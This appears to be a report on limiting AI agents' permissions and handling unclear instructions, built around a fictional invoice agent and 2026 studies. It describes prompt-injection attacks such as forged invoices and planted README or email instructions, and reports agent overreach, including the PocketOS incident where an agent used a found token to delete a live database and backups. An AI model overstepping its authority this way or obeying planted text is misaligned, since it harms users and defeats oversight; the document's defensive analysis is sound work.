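Unneeded permissions matter more because agents do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The paper attributes this to most systems checking permissions only when the agent acts, which gives the model no reason to consider them while it plans.

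### Excess authority

Excess authority is the set of permissions granted minus those that the chosen plan needs. Zhou and Zhang write G for the permissions available under the current grant and A(π) for those that a plan π requires. In that notation:

**excess authority = G \ A(π)**

The backslash means "everything in the first set that is not in the second".

The fictional invoice agent could follow one of two plans. Under the lookup plan, it reads each invoice, finds the supplier's bank account in the company's records and pays that account. Under the update plan, it first copies the bank details from each invoice into the supplier record, to keep the record current, and then pays. If no supplier has changed banks that week, both plans send the same payments to the same accounts.

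| Permission granted | Lookup plan | Update plan |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Needed | Needed |
| Read supplier records | Needed | Needed |
| Edit supplier records | Excess | Needed |
| Schedule payments of up to 10,000 euros | Needed | Needed |

The update plan is more dangerous than the lookup plan, even though it uses every permission granted and the lookup plan leaves one unused. Under the update plan, an agent that receives a forged invoice will copy the attacker's account into the record and pay it. A low figure for excess authority shows only that the permissions fit the plan, and a reckless plan can use all of them.

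Zhou and Zhang therefore want least privilege to begin with the choice of plan. The agent should look for plans that do the job well enough and fit within the current grant (A(π) ⊆ G), then compare how much access and disclosure each one involves. It should propose a larger grant, a more modest result or a question to the user only if it finds no such plan. If the fictional company removes the permission to edit records, the lookup plan still fits but the update plan doesn't, so the agent would have to refer a changed bank account to a person.

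The result also depends on how finely the company divides its permissions. If the agent has to make one payment of 4,300 euros to supplier 212, the payment permission counts as fully needed in the table, although it covers any supplier and any amount up to 10,000 euros. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, identifies this as a general weakness of OAuth, whose scopes cover a type of operation, such as making transfers, even when the task requires only one transfer of 100 dollars to Bob.

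There may not be a single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the fictional agent could confirm a supplier's bank account from either the signed contract or last year's bank statements. Neither permission includes the other, so the company has to decide which documents it would rather expose. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines such cases and notes that one benchmark of agents' tool choices discards scenarios in which reviewers find the difference in privilege ambiguous. Scores on that benchmark therefore leave out some of the hardest decisions.

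### Fixed roles, task grants and grants that grow

A company can choose permissions once for a role, again for each task, or in stages while the agent works.

| Arrangement | In the fictional company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | The invoice agent always holds all four permissions | Excess on every task that needs fewer |
| Task grant | Anna's request produces a grant for this week's invoices | Someone or something must interpret the request correctly |
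| Growing grant | The agent starts with read access and requests more when it needs it | Frequent interruptions, and a grant that may never shrink |

Fixed roles are easy to audit and suit an agent that does much the same work every day. Noyan objects in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that, during every task, such an agent holds every tool its role might need. A hijacked model cannot misuse a credential that the agent doesn't have.

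PAuth takes the task grant furthest. It treats a task submitted in ordinary language as authorization for the specific operations the task implies. That works well for "send 100 dollars to Bob". But Anna's sentence doesn't include a supplier or amount, so the system would have to get them from the invoices, which come from outsiders. Surapani and colleagues also warn that dividing tasks this way can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may result in requests for more than the user intended.

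The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. Zhou and Zhang suggest a similar approach. The agent first gets enough access to explore, uses what it finds to look for a plan that works within that access, and then makes a separate request for anything more. For the fictional agent, exploring means reading invoices and supplier records, which moves no money.

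If an agent's permissions can grow, there must also be a way to reduce them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes authority that expands and contracts below a ceiling set by the user or organisation. For example, a trading agent might lose permission to place live orders during a market disruption its testers never considered, even though neither the agent nor its credentials had changed.

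A company can combine all three. Noyan's design uses the role as an upper limit, sets permissions within it for each task, and forbids certain combinations. At the fictional company, the agent would start each task with read access, gain permission to pay known accounts once it has a plan, and need Anna's approval for anything beyond that.

### Finding the smallest permissions for a plan

MiniScope, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM Research (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), takes the agent's plan as given and calculates which permissions cover it. It uses the OAuth scopes that services already publish, each of which allows a set of operations. If one scope allows everything that another does and more, MiniScope places it higher in a hierarchy. The names of scopes are poor guides to how much they allow. In Google Calendar, for example, the scopes for reading only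 public events or only one's own events allow more operations than the general scope for reading events.

The agent submits its plan as a list of calls, and MiniScope solves a small optimisation problem:

```
minimise    the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v
such that   every call in the plan has at least one
            selected scope that allows it
```

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Suppose the fictional invoice agent needs to look up a supplier and list past payments, and the accounting service offers three scopes:

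| Scope | Cost | Look up a supplier | List past payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| suppliers.read | 4 | Yes | No |
| payments.read | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| accounts.all | 20 | Yes | Yes |

Choosing the lowest-weight scope for each call separately would give suppliers.read and payments.read, with a total weight of 9. The solver selects payments.read alone, which covers every call and has a weight of 5. Such overlaps are common in practice. For example, an application can reach 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

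If the plan needs scopes the user hasn't granted, MiniScope prompts the user to allow them once, for the session or permanently, or to refuse. It also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and blocks calls outside the granted scopes.

Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. They gave five other models the same plans and scope descriptions and told them to choose the least privilege. The three proprietary models matched the solver in 70–83% of cases and the two open ones in 20–34%. On requests that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many. Newer models may do better. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time.

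The test counted the solver's own answer as correct, so it can't show whether the solver's definition of cost is sensible. That definition counts operations, which gives reading a setting the same weight as deleting a message. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another definition, but someone then has to decide how much worse deleting is than reading.

Zhu and colleagues found six overprivileged configurations among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined. In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when scopes covering 32 would have been enough for its tools. The scopes allowed the connector to change and delete emails, although the interface advertised only reading. Any company's security team can make the same comparison with lists of an agent's tools and scopes.

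### Setting limits before the agent reads anything untrusted

MiniScope doesn't check whether the plan is a good one. If the fictional invoice agent proposes the update plan, the solver will find the smallest set of permissions for it. Two other systems instead try to predict which permissions the task should need, before any outsider's text can influence the prediction.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a Google prototype. When a user submits a task, a language model writes a policy for it. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation, example policies and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the date and folder names. It does not receive the contents of emails or files. Ordinary code then enforces the policy, so instructions in text the agent reads later cannot override it.

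In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send emails from Alice to work.com addresses if the subject line contains "urgent", and forbids it from deleting any. Each rule comes with a written reason that a person can check. Checking is worthwhile here because the reason limits recipients to people on the work email list, while the rule accepts any work.com address.

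The test used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old, and ran each of 20 file and email tasks five times on a simulated company computer. Without a policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The last result means little because every task required a change. To test security, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The security test covered one attack on one basic agent, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

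Keeping untrusted text away from the policy model also hides information it may need. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the policy model can't determine which actions to allow without reading the email. The fictional company would face the same problem, because the policy model could limit payments to accounts on record but couldn't identify which invoices were due.

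*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents with CapScope. A model is given the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files the task will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a limit on permissions that stays fixed for the session. A coordinating agent divides the work among sub-agents, each of which gets only some of the permissions within that limit. For example, the sub-agent that repairs the program can edit it, but the one that runs the tests cannot.

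The experiment used five small Python programs, each with one bug, and instructions planted in five kinds of places, such as a README file or the output of a test. Each combination of program and place was run three times under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 300 runs, 75 per set, all with the model qwen3.5-flash. The planted action was always plausible but unnecessary for the repair, such as writing to another project file.

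| Rules | Planted action carried out | Bug repaired | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list barely helped, because the planted actions looked like normal work. A policy tailored to the task helped somewhat, but it had to include every permission any agent needed, so the agent that read the planted text could also act on it. Most of the improvement came with dividing permissions among the agents. A company that limits permissions for each task but runs a single agent shouldn't expect a result close to 3 in 75.

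Tasks took longer with CapScope, partly because the model often kept retrying a blocked action. The test covered only five small repairs and one model, so it doesn't show how well CapScope would handle a long task, where the prediction has more chances to omit something.

All three systems enforce their limits with ordinary code, but each still relies on a model somewhere.

| System | What a model decides | What can go wrong |
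|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | The plan that the solver has to cover | The plan includes a harmful step, and the user grants the permission for it |
| Conseca | The rules for the task | Loose rules let a harmful action through, and tight ones stop the work |
| CapScope | The predicted ceiling, and the share that each sub-agent requests | In two runs, the ceiling lacked a permission that the repair needed; the three successful attacks fell within permissions that CapScope had granted |

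The fictional company could use these methods most safely by letting a model propose the limits for a kind of task, having a person correct them once, and reusing the corrected limits. That works for weekly invoices, but it would be much less practical for a general assistant that rarely gets the same task twice.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose the fictional company also lets the invoice agent send email, so that it can ask suppliers about missing details. The agent can now send every supplier's bank details to a stranger. It could not do this with read access alone, and it would have little to disclose if it could send email but not read private data.

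Measuring excess authority won't reveal this, because a plan for answering suppliers' questions needs both permissions. Reviewing permissions one at a time won't reveal it either. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five permissions form 10 pairs, while 20 form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, puts forbidden combinations into the grant itself. A grant has four parts: permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D) and prohibited combinations of actions (X). When one agent delegates to another, the system combines their grants as follows:

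**(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

The permitted sets can only shrink and the list of prohibitions can only grow, so no agent further down the chain can remove a prohibition. The system also keeps a history of the session, because it needs a record of what the agent has already done. The order of actions can matter too. An agent that sends an email and then reads the bank details hasn't leaked them in that email, but one that reads them first might have. Muruaga's software can handle ordered sequences of more than two actions.

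The protection depends on how a company sorts its tools into types of action. If the fictional company classes both "send email" and "save draft" as "write", the rule will also block harmless drafts. If it forgets that the payment tool includes a free-text message to the recipient, the agent can leak data through that message. Even a correct rule can block useful work, since answering a supplier's question about its own invoice involves reading a record and then sending an email. Information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and where it may go, can distinguish such a reply from a leak.

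Permissions held by different agents in a company can also combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats how they might do so as a question for the design stage. If one agent can read supplier records and another can send email, it matters whether the first can pass messages to the second. Reviewing each agent's account separately would miss that connection.

Repeating a permitted action can also do harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that Conseca judges each action separately, so it can't distinguish one harmless email from a harmful flood of them. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one, and they buy two. To prevent this, the system needs a shared record of the limit, in which an agent reserves a purchase before making it. The system must check the limit and record the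 reservation in a single step, or both agents could reserve the one permitted purchase.

### What an approval request should show

Approval is a person's explicit consent to one action or to a wider grant. Asking for approval is different from asking what a task means, although an agent might do both in one message. Zhou and Zhang recommend telling the person what additional access their approval would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. Many requests give less information. MiniScope, for instance, shows the service's own short description of each scope, so the user learns what kind of access the agent wants but not what it is about to do.

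For the fictional payment of 4,300 euros to a changed bank account, the difference might look like this:

| What Anna needs to know | Poor request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "Allow access to payments?" | Pay 4,300 euros to supplier 212 |
| Anything unusual | Nothing shown | The bank account differs from the one on record |
| Where the information came from | Nothing shown | An email received at 9:40, which nobody has confirmed |
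| What her consent covers | All payments this session | This payment only, until 17:00 |
| The alternative | Refuse | Pay the account on record, or wait while someone phones the supplier |

The program should fill in these facts from the invoice and the supplier record. If the model wrote the request, text in a forged invoice could lead it to describe the new account as confirmed.

The credential sent to the payment service must also carry the limits Anna approved. Showing her a precise request achieves little if her click produces a general permission. Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the credential made from it permits the agent to send any email. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and delivers the message to anyone.

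### Binding consent to one operation

SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, avoids that loss by making one operation the thing that a user approves. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, divide the work among three parties. The requester, here the agent, wants something done. The authorizer is the person who may consent. The custodian is a separate component that holds the password, key or other secret and is the only party that uses it. In the fictional company, a payment could proceed as follows:

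1. The invoice agent describes the operation in a standard form: pay 4,300 euros to supplier 212 at a stated bank account.
2. The custodian supplies a fresh value for this request, so that nobody can reuse an old consent.
3. Anna sees the operation and signs a grant for it.
4. The custodian checks that her signature matches the operation, uses the secret to make the payment and returns the result.

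The agent never receives the secret or any authority it could use again. If it changed the amount to 4,800 euros after step 3, the signature would no longer match and the custodian would refuse. SUDP requires Anna's consent to the details themselves, whereas a transaction token can fix the same details without her seeing them.

Anna can still consent unwisely, because she can sign for a fraudster's account as easily as for a legitimate one. The company also has to trust the custodian to show her the operation it will carry out.

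Even a precise approval can become outdated before the agent acts on it. Suppose Anna approves a payment at 10:02, the company learns at 14:00 that someone has hacked the supplier's email, and the payment is still queued to leave at 16:00. Shajari proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority and recording that number with every authorised action. When the authority changes, the number goes up, and the component that carries out the action rejects anything with an old number. Shajari tested this only with simulated trades. A simpler system could instead repeat its checks just before sending the payment.

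### Why people stop reading the requests

In a post on agent identity, which the Japanese technology site @IT dates to 27 August 2026, NIST's specialists warn against relying on a person to approve every operation. Agents often need new data or tools partway through a job, and the specialists expect asking each time to cause consent fatigue, in which users click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. The approvals then no longer give the company the accountability it introduced them for.

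Their argument rests on an analogy with attacks on multi-factor authentication, where a thief who already has a password sends the victim repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one. The analogy is plausible but imperfect, because the victim never started those logins, whereas Anna assigned the work that the agent's requests are about, and most of the requests are legitimate. That could make her even less suspicious. The post includes no measurements of how people respond to agents' requests.

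Zhu and colleagues simulated how often MiniScope would ask users for confirmation. A language model generated roughly 500 typical Gmail tasks, about three months' worth, and the four simulated users ranged from one who always granted permanent access to one who allowed everything only once. MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of the tasks, or about 90 to 300 requests, depending on the user. For the user simulated by a language model, a system that asked about each type of operation separately needed four times as many confirmations as MiniScope. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work with confirmation rates of 10–20% for agents that operate websites and other graphical interfaces, and 30–60% for sensitive tasks such as clinical ones.

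These figures measure the number of interruptions, and simulated users don't get tired. The tests of Conseca and CapScope involved no human approvals. The case against frequent requests therefore rests on common sense and experience with login prompts, and none of these tests shows how frequent requests can be before people stop reading them.

A company could measure the habit by including test requests that people should reject. The overall approval rate would be misleading on its own, because if 98 of 100 requests are legitimate, a careful reader approves 98 and a careless one perhaps all 100. The fictional company could add 20 test requests over several months, each with an obvious fault such as an unknown supplier, and block the payments behind them. If Anna approved 6 of the 20, the company would know that it couldn't rely on her approval as its main protection.

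Some designs send fewer decisions to people by automating the easy ones. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, a research system that applies the user's standing rules first and passes the remaining decisions to an assistant, which can consult the user. To judge such an assistant, a company needs to know both the share of harmful actions it allows and the share of harmless ones it blocks. A supplier's advertised accuracy of 98% doesn't show how the errors divide between the two. Suppose an assistant for the fictional company handled 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and missed 10% of the harmful ones while blocking 2% of the rest. It would allow one harmful action and block about 20 harmless ones.

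### Approving a plan in advance

NIST's specialists briefly mention that having a person approve a "flight plan" for the agent's actions can also reduce consent fatigue. They credit AI model providers with this work and say it can keep sensitive information out of prompts too. @IT interprets this to mean that the user defines the permitted actions beforehand and the system stops the agent if it goes beyond them.

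A flight plan for the fictional invoice agent might read:

- Pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros each, and no more than 50,000 euros in total this week.
- Pay only suppliers already on record, at accounts that have not changed in the past 30 days.
- Do not edit supplier records.
- Ask Anna about everything else. This plan expires on Friday at 17:00.

If 54 of the week's 60 invoices fit the plan, Anna gets 6 further requests instead of 60, and those 6 deserve her attention. Ordinary code must be able to enforce the plan. If the plan exists only as text in the model's context, persuasive text in an invoice might lead the agent to ignore it.

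Planning in advance brings back the original difficulty, since Anna approves the plan before anyone knows what the invoices contain. If the plan is too narrow, she will still get requests, but a plan broad enough to avoid them all is a fixed role with an expiry date. She could use the first few weeks of requests to adjust the plan, adding any kind of request that she has checked and approved every time, unless a mistake would be hard to undo.

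Changes to bank details should stay out of the plan no matter how often they turn out to be genuine, because one false change can redirect every later payment to that supplier. The fictional company would require Anna to phone the supplier about each change, using a number already on record.

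## What does an agent do when its instructions are incomplete or wrong?

The controls above limit what the fictional invoice agent may do, but they don't establish what Anna meant. When her request is incomplete or mistaken, the agent still has to choose a next step, and its permissions will usually allow several.

### Five ways an instruction can fail

| Problem | Example from the fictional company | What the agent could notice |
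|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Anna asks the agent to pay supplier 212 a deposit but gives no amount | The payment needs an amount |
| Ambiguity | She asks it to pay "the March invoice", and the supplier sent two in March | Two invoices fit |
| False premise | She asks it to repeat a payment that failed, but the payment went through | The payment history shows a completed payment |
| Conflicting instructions | Standing instructions require payment by the due date. Anna has put supplier 212 on hold during a dispute, and its invoice is due today | The two instructions call for different actions |
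| Lost instruction | At 9:00 she tells the agent not to pay supplier 212 until she has phoned them. By 15:00, after 200 invoices, her message is no longer in the model's context | Nothing |

An instruction is underspecified when a missing detail or an ambiguity leaves open something the agent must settle before it can act correctly. A false premise leaves no such gap. The request to repeat the payment is complete, so the agent will find the mistake only if it checks the payment history first.

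Lost instructions are even harder to catch. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the agent program may shorten or drop older messages, including instructions. The model then plans from a context that looks complete. The fictional company could guard against this by having Anna block supplier 212 in the payment service, where the block would apply regardless of what is in the model's context.

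### Ask, assume, proceed or stop

If the agent finds two March invoices, it can ask Anna which one she means. It can also make a narrow assumption and report it, for example by paying only the overdue invoice and telling her that the other is still unpaid. It can proceed, paying one or both without mentioning the doubt, or it can stop and pay neither.

If the agent proceeds, Anna won't learn of the problem until a supplier complains or she notices the missing money. Stopping is safe only if she finds out about it. If the agent stops without explanation, the invoice stays unpaid and she doesn't know what the agent needs from her.

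The agent can often look for the answer first. A purchase order might show which invoice Anna meant, without taking any of her time. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent can use information it finds to make a decision, but that information doesn't give it any authority. The purchase order can identify the invoice, but a sentence in it allowing payments of 15,000 euros would not raise the agent's limit of 10,000.

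### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by what that guess would cost, exceeds the cost of asking:

**ask if p × L > c**

Here p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the burden of interrupting someone. The rule assumes that the answer would settle the matter. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version, which compares the expected benefit of a question with the effort it demands of the user. In tests on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this version matched or beat the best alternatives the researchers had tuned by hand.

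Suppose supplier 212 sends the fictional company an invoice for 20,000 euros. This is above the agent's limit, so it can only propose the payment for Anna's approval. The supplier has two bank accounts on record, and there is a 5% chance that the agent has picked the wrong one. If the money went to the wrong account, the company could not get it back. Asking Anna would cost about 5 euros of her time.

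| Decision | p | L (euros) | p × L (euros) | c (euros) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, if nobody checked it | 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5 | Ask |
| Payment, if Anna catches 70% of errors when approving | 1.5% | 20,000 | 300 | 5 | Ask |
| Accounting label on one invoice | 20% | 2 | 0.40 | 5 | Assume and report |
| The same label on 500 invoices | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | Ask once |

The 70% comes from the fictional test in the previous section, in which Anna approved 6 of 20 faulty requests and caught the other 14. Even with her check, the expected loss is 60 times the cost of a question. She has to read the approval request anyway, so the agent can add the question about the two accounts without taking much more of her time.

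The agent is more likely to be wrong about the label, but someone can correct it in a moment. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a user can correct an action, acting also provides information. If the agent labels the invoice "office supplies" and reports it, the agent can learn the right label from Anna's correction without asking her first. This works only if the label has no other effect. If a label such as "approved" released a payment, changing it back would not return the money.

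The last row shows why an agent shouldn't apply the rule to each invoice separately. If the agent is about to make the same guess 500 times, it may be worth asking first, even if it wouldn't be for a single invoice.

The rule also helps an agent choose which question to ask. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests this by giving an agent a decision to make while a person holds some of the facts. Each decision is an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best choice. In the fictional payment, learning the correct bank account would change what the agent does, but learning the name of the employee who ordered the goods probably would not.

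An agent has to estimate p and L before it can use the rule, and an agent that hasn't noticed a problem will treat p as zero. If it followed the rule, it would then never ask Anna about a payment that had already gone through.

### How often agents notice and ask

An early test, ToolEmu (2023), used a language model to simulate tools and examined the risks of incomplete instructions. More recent experiments remove specific information from tasks that agents could otherwise finish.

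In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks this way and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing information. The table shows part of their results for 100 tasks that involve finding and using the right tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Trials with a question | Solved without the question tool | Solved with it |
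|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

With complete instructions, these models solved 87–100% of the tasks, partly because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that leading models could do. When instructions were incomplete, asking questions recovered much of the loss but never all of it. How often the models asked also varied with the type of work. On code repairs, Sonnet asked in 11% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in none, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and improved from 69% to 91%. A company therefore can't assume an agent that asks readily about code will also ask readily about invoices.

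Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be more dangerous than leaving the detail out. Agents often made a confident but wrong assumption about what the phrase meant, whereas an obvious omission might prompt them to ask.

Missing limits are a different problem, because an agent can finish the job without them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares complete instructions for 48 tasks with six faulty versions of each. It covers 20,160 runs of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four agent programs. In the table, "context" means information such as which data source to use, and "limits" means rules about what the agent may do or access.

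| Fault in the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents that weren't told the limits finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but they broke a limit in about 95% of runs. The researchers had removed the rules they scored the agents against and deliberately put restricted tools within reach, so the agents weren't disobeying instructions. Still, the result shows how little a company can rely on unwritten rules. If the fictional company never tells the invoice agent to stay out of payroll files, and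 the agent's account can open them, the agent may do so.

Asking questions would have helped mainly when the goal was unclear. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs with faulty instructions in one program, NullClaw, and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Nobody answered, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit by substituting the results each agent achieved with complete instructions. By this estimate, questions would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing.

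Agents also need missing information early enough to use it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents this information at set points during a task. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, 78% succeeded in at least one of three attempts when the information came 10% of the way through. When it came halfway through, the figure was 44%, barely above the 40% for agents that never received it. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer. Some of these averages are based on few cases, but the pattern is plausible because nearly everything an agent does depends on its understanding of the goal.

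In a separate set of 300 sessions, agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet asked halfway through, which was late for a question about the goal. The fictional agent would do better to read the week's invoices first, since reading them changes nothing, and then ask Anna its questions before making any payment.

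### Whether agents weigh the cost of a mistake

Under the rule for asking, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old files or reversing a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated what the user wanted and which target to act on, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. The agents worked in isolated test environments and could act without confirmation.

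Agents did worst when the target was unclear. When the instruction named one exact target, they acted in 70.9% of runs, and 67.9% of those runs were correct and went no further than necessary. With the vaguest references, they still acted in 59.5% of runs, but only 8.6% of those met the same standard. They typically chose a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it.

Agents were almost as likely to act when the damage from a mistake could spread through a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). In the rule's terms, they responded weakly to p and hardly at all to L. Ji and colleagues tested only two levels of possible damage, so a starker warning might have had more effect.

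The agents changed the wrong object or went further than necessary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, depending on the model and agent program. Among runs in which they acted, the range was 55.8–67.8%. The second range is better known because it appears in the paper's abstract, which doesn't mention that it covers only runs in which the agent acted.

How often agents asked varied far more. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs and DeepSeek V4 in 1.7%. The rate also depended on the agent program. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. They also found that agents asked more when the target was less clear, but not consistently more when the user's intention was less clear. An agent that sees four old files can ask which one to delete, but it has nothing specific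 to ask about when the purpose is vague.

For the fictional company, the safest response is to set L outside the model. Its payment service could require a confirmed answer before paying any supplier with two accounts on record, however confident the model is.

### Doing more than anyone asked

An agent can overreach even when its instructions are clear enough. Overreach means doing more than it was asked or authorised to do, with no attacker involved. Zhou and Zhang note that finishing a task doesn't prove that an agent stayed within the user's authority, so a test that scores only completion will miss overreach.

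*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task didn't call for it, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help plan a travel budget. If Anna asked the fictional agent to pay one invoice, it would commit action overreach by also correcting the supplier's address, and data overreach by reading her other correspondence to find out why the invoice was late.

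Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured overreach in 500 harmless tasks. In one, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents in the paper's illustration deleted the credentials.

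The table gives the share of runs with overreach for three models in four agent programs.

| Agent program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The same Sonnet model overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as a program that asks before continuing. A company that tests a model in one program therefore can't assume the result will hold in another. The exact rates are less reliable, because a human reviewer who checked 50 runs agreed with only 76% of the automatic overreach verdicts, though all the disagreements involved one type of task.

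Agents overreached less when their instructions stated what the user had authorised. Qu and colleagues removed that statement from 76 tasks. In Claude Code, overreach rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. The effect was much smaller across the more varied main set, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6, but a sentence about limits takes almost no effort to write.

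*SNARE* (2026) reports overreach in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agent programs and five models. It searched for tasks likely to provoke the behaviour, so the figure is a poor guide to how often agents overreach in everyday work.

### Instructed, permitted and done

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The published accounts rely largely on a post by its founder, Jer Crane, who had reason to stress his suppliers' failings. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that he had contacted lawyers.

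The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it had a problem with credentials. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reports that it found an access token elsewhere in the system. The token was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

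The agent used the token to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the credential problem. The volume held the live database and its backups. Railway required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS restored an older partial backup, but customers had lost recent reservations. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* puts the loss at about three months of data.

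Accounts differ on what the agent had been told. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a command to clean up unused resources, which would make the incident a case of ambiguity. But the same article quotes the agent's reply that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and The Indian Express also reports that the agent acted on its own initiative, which fits overreach better.

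The agent's reply also stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, although several outlets called it a confession. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, and such an explanation may not match what produced the earlier decision.

The agent had written rules. The one it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the rule, read strictly, did not cover it. According to HotHardware, Crane thought both Cursor's rules and his company's own had failed.

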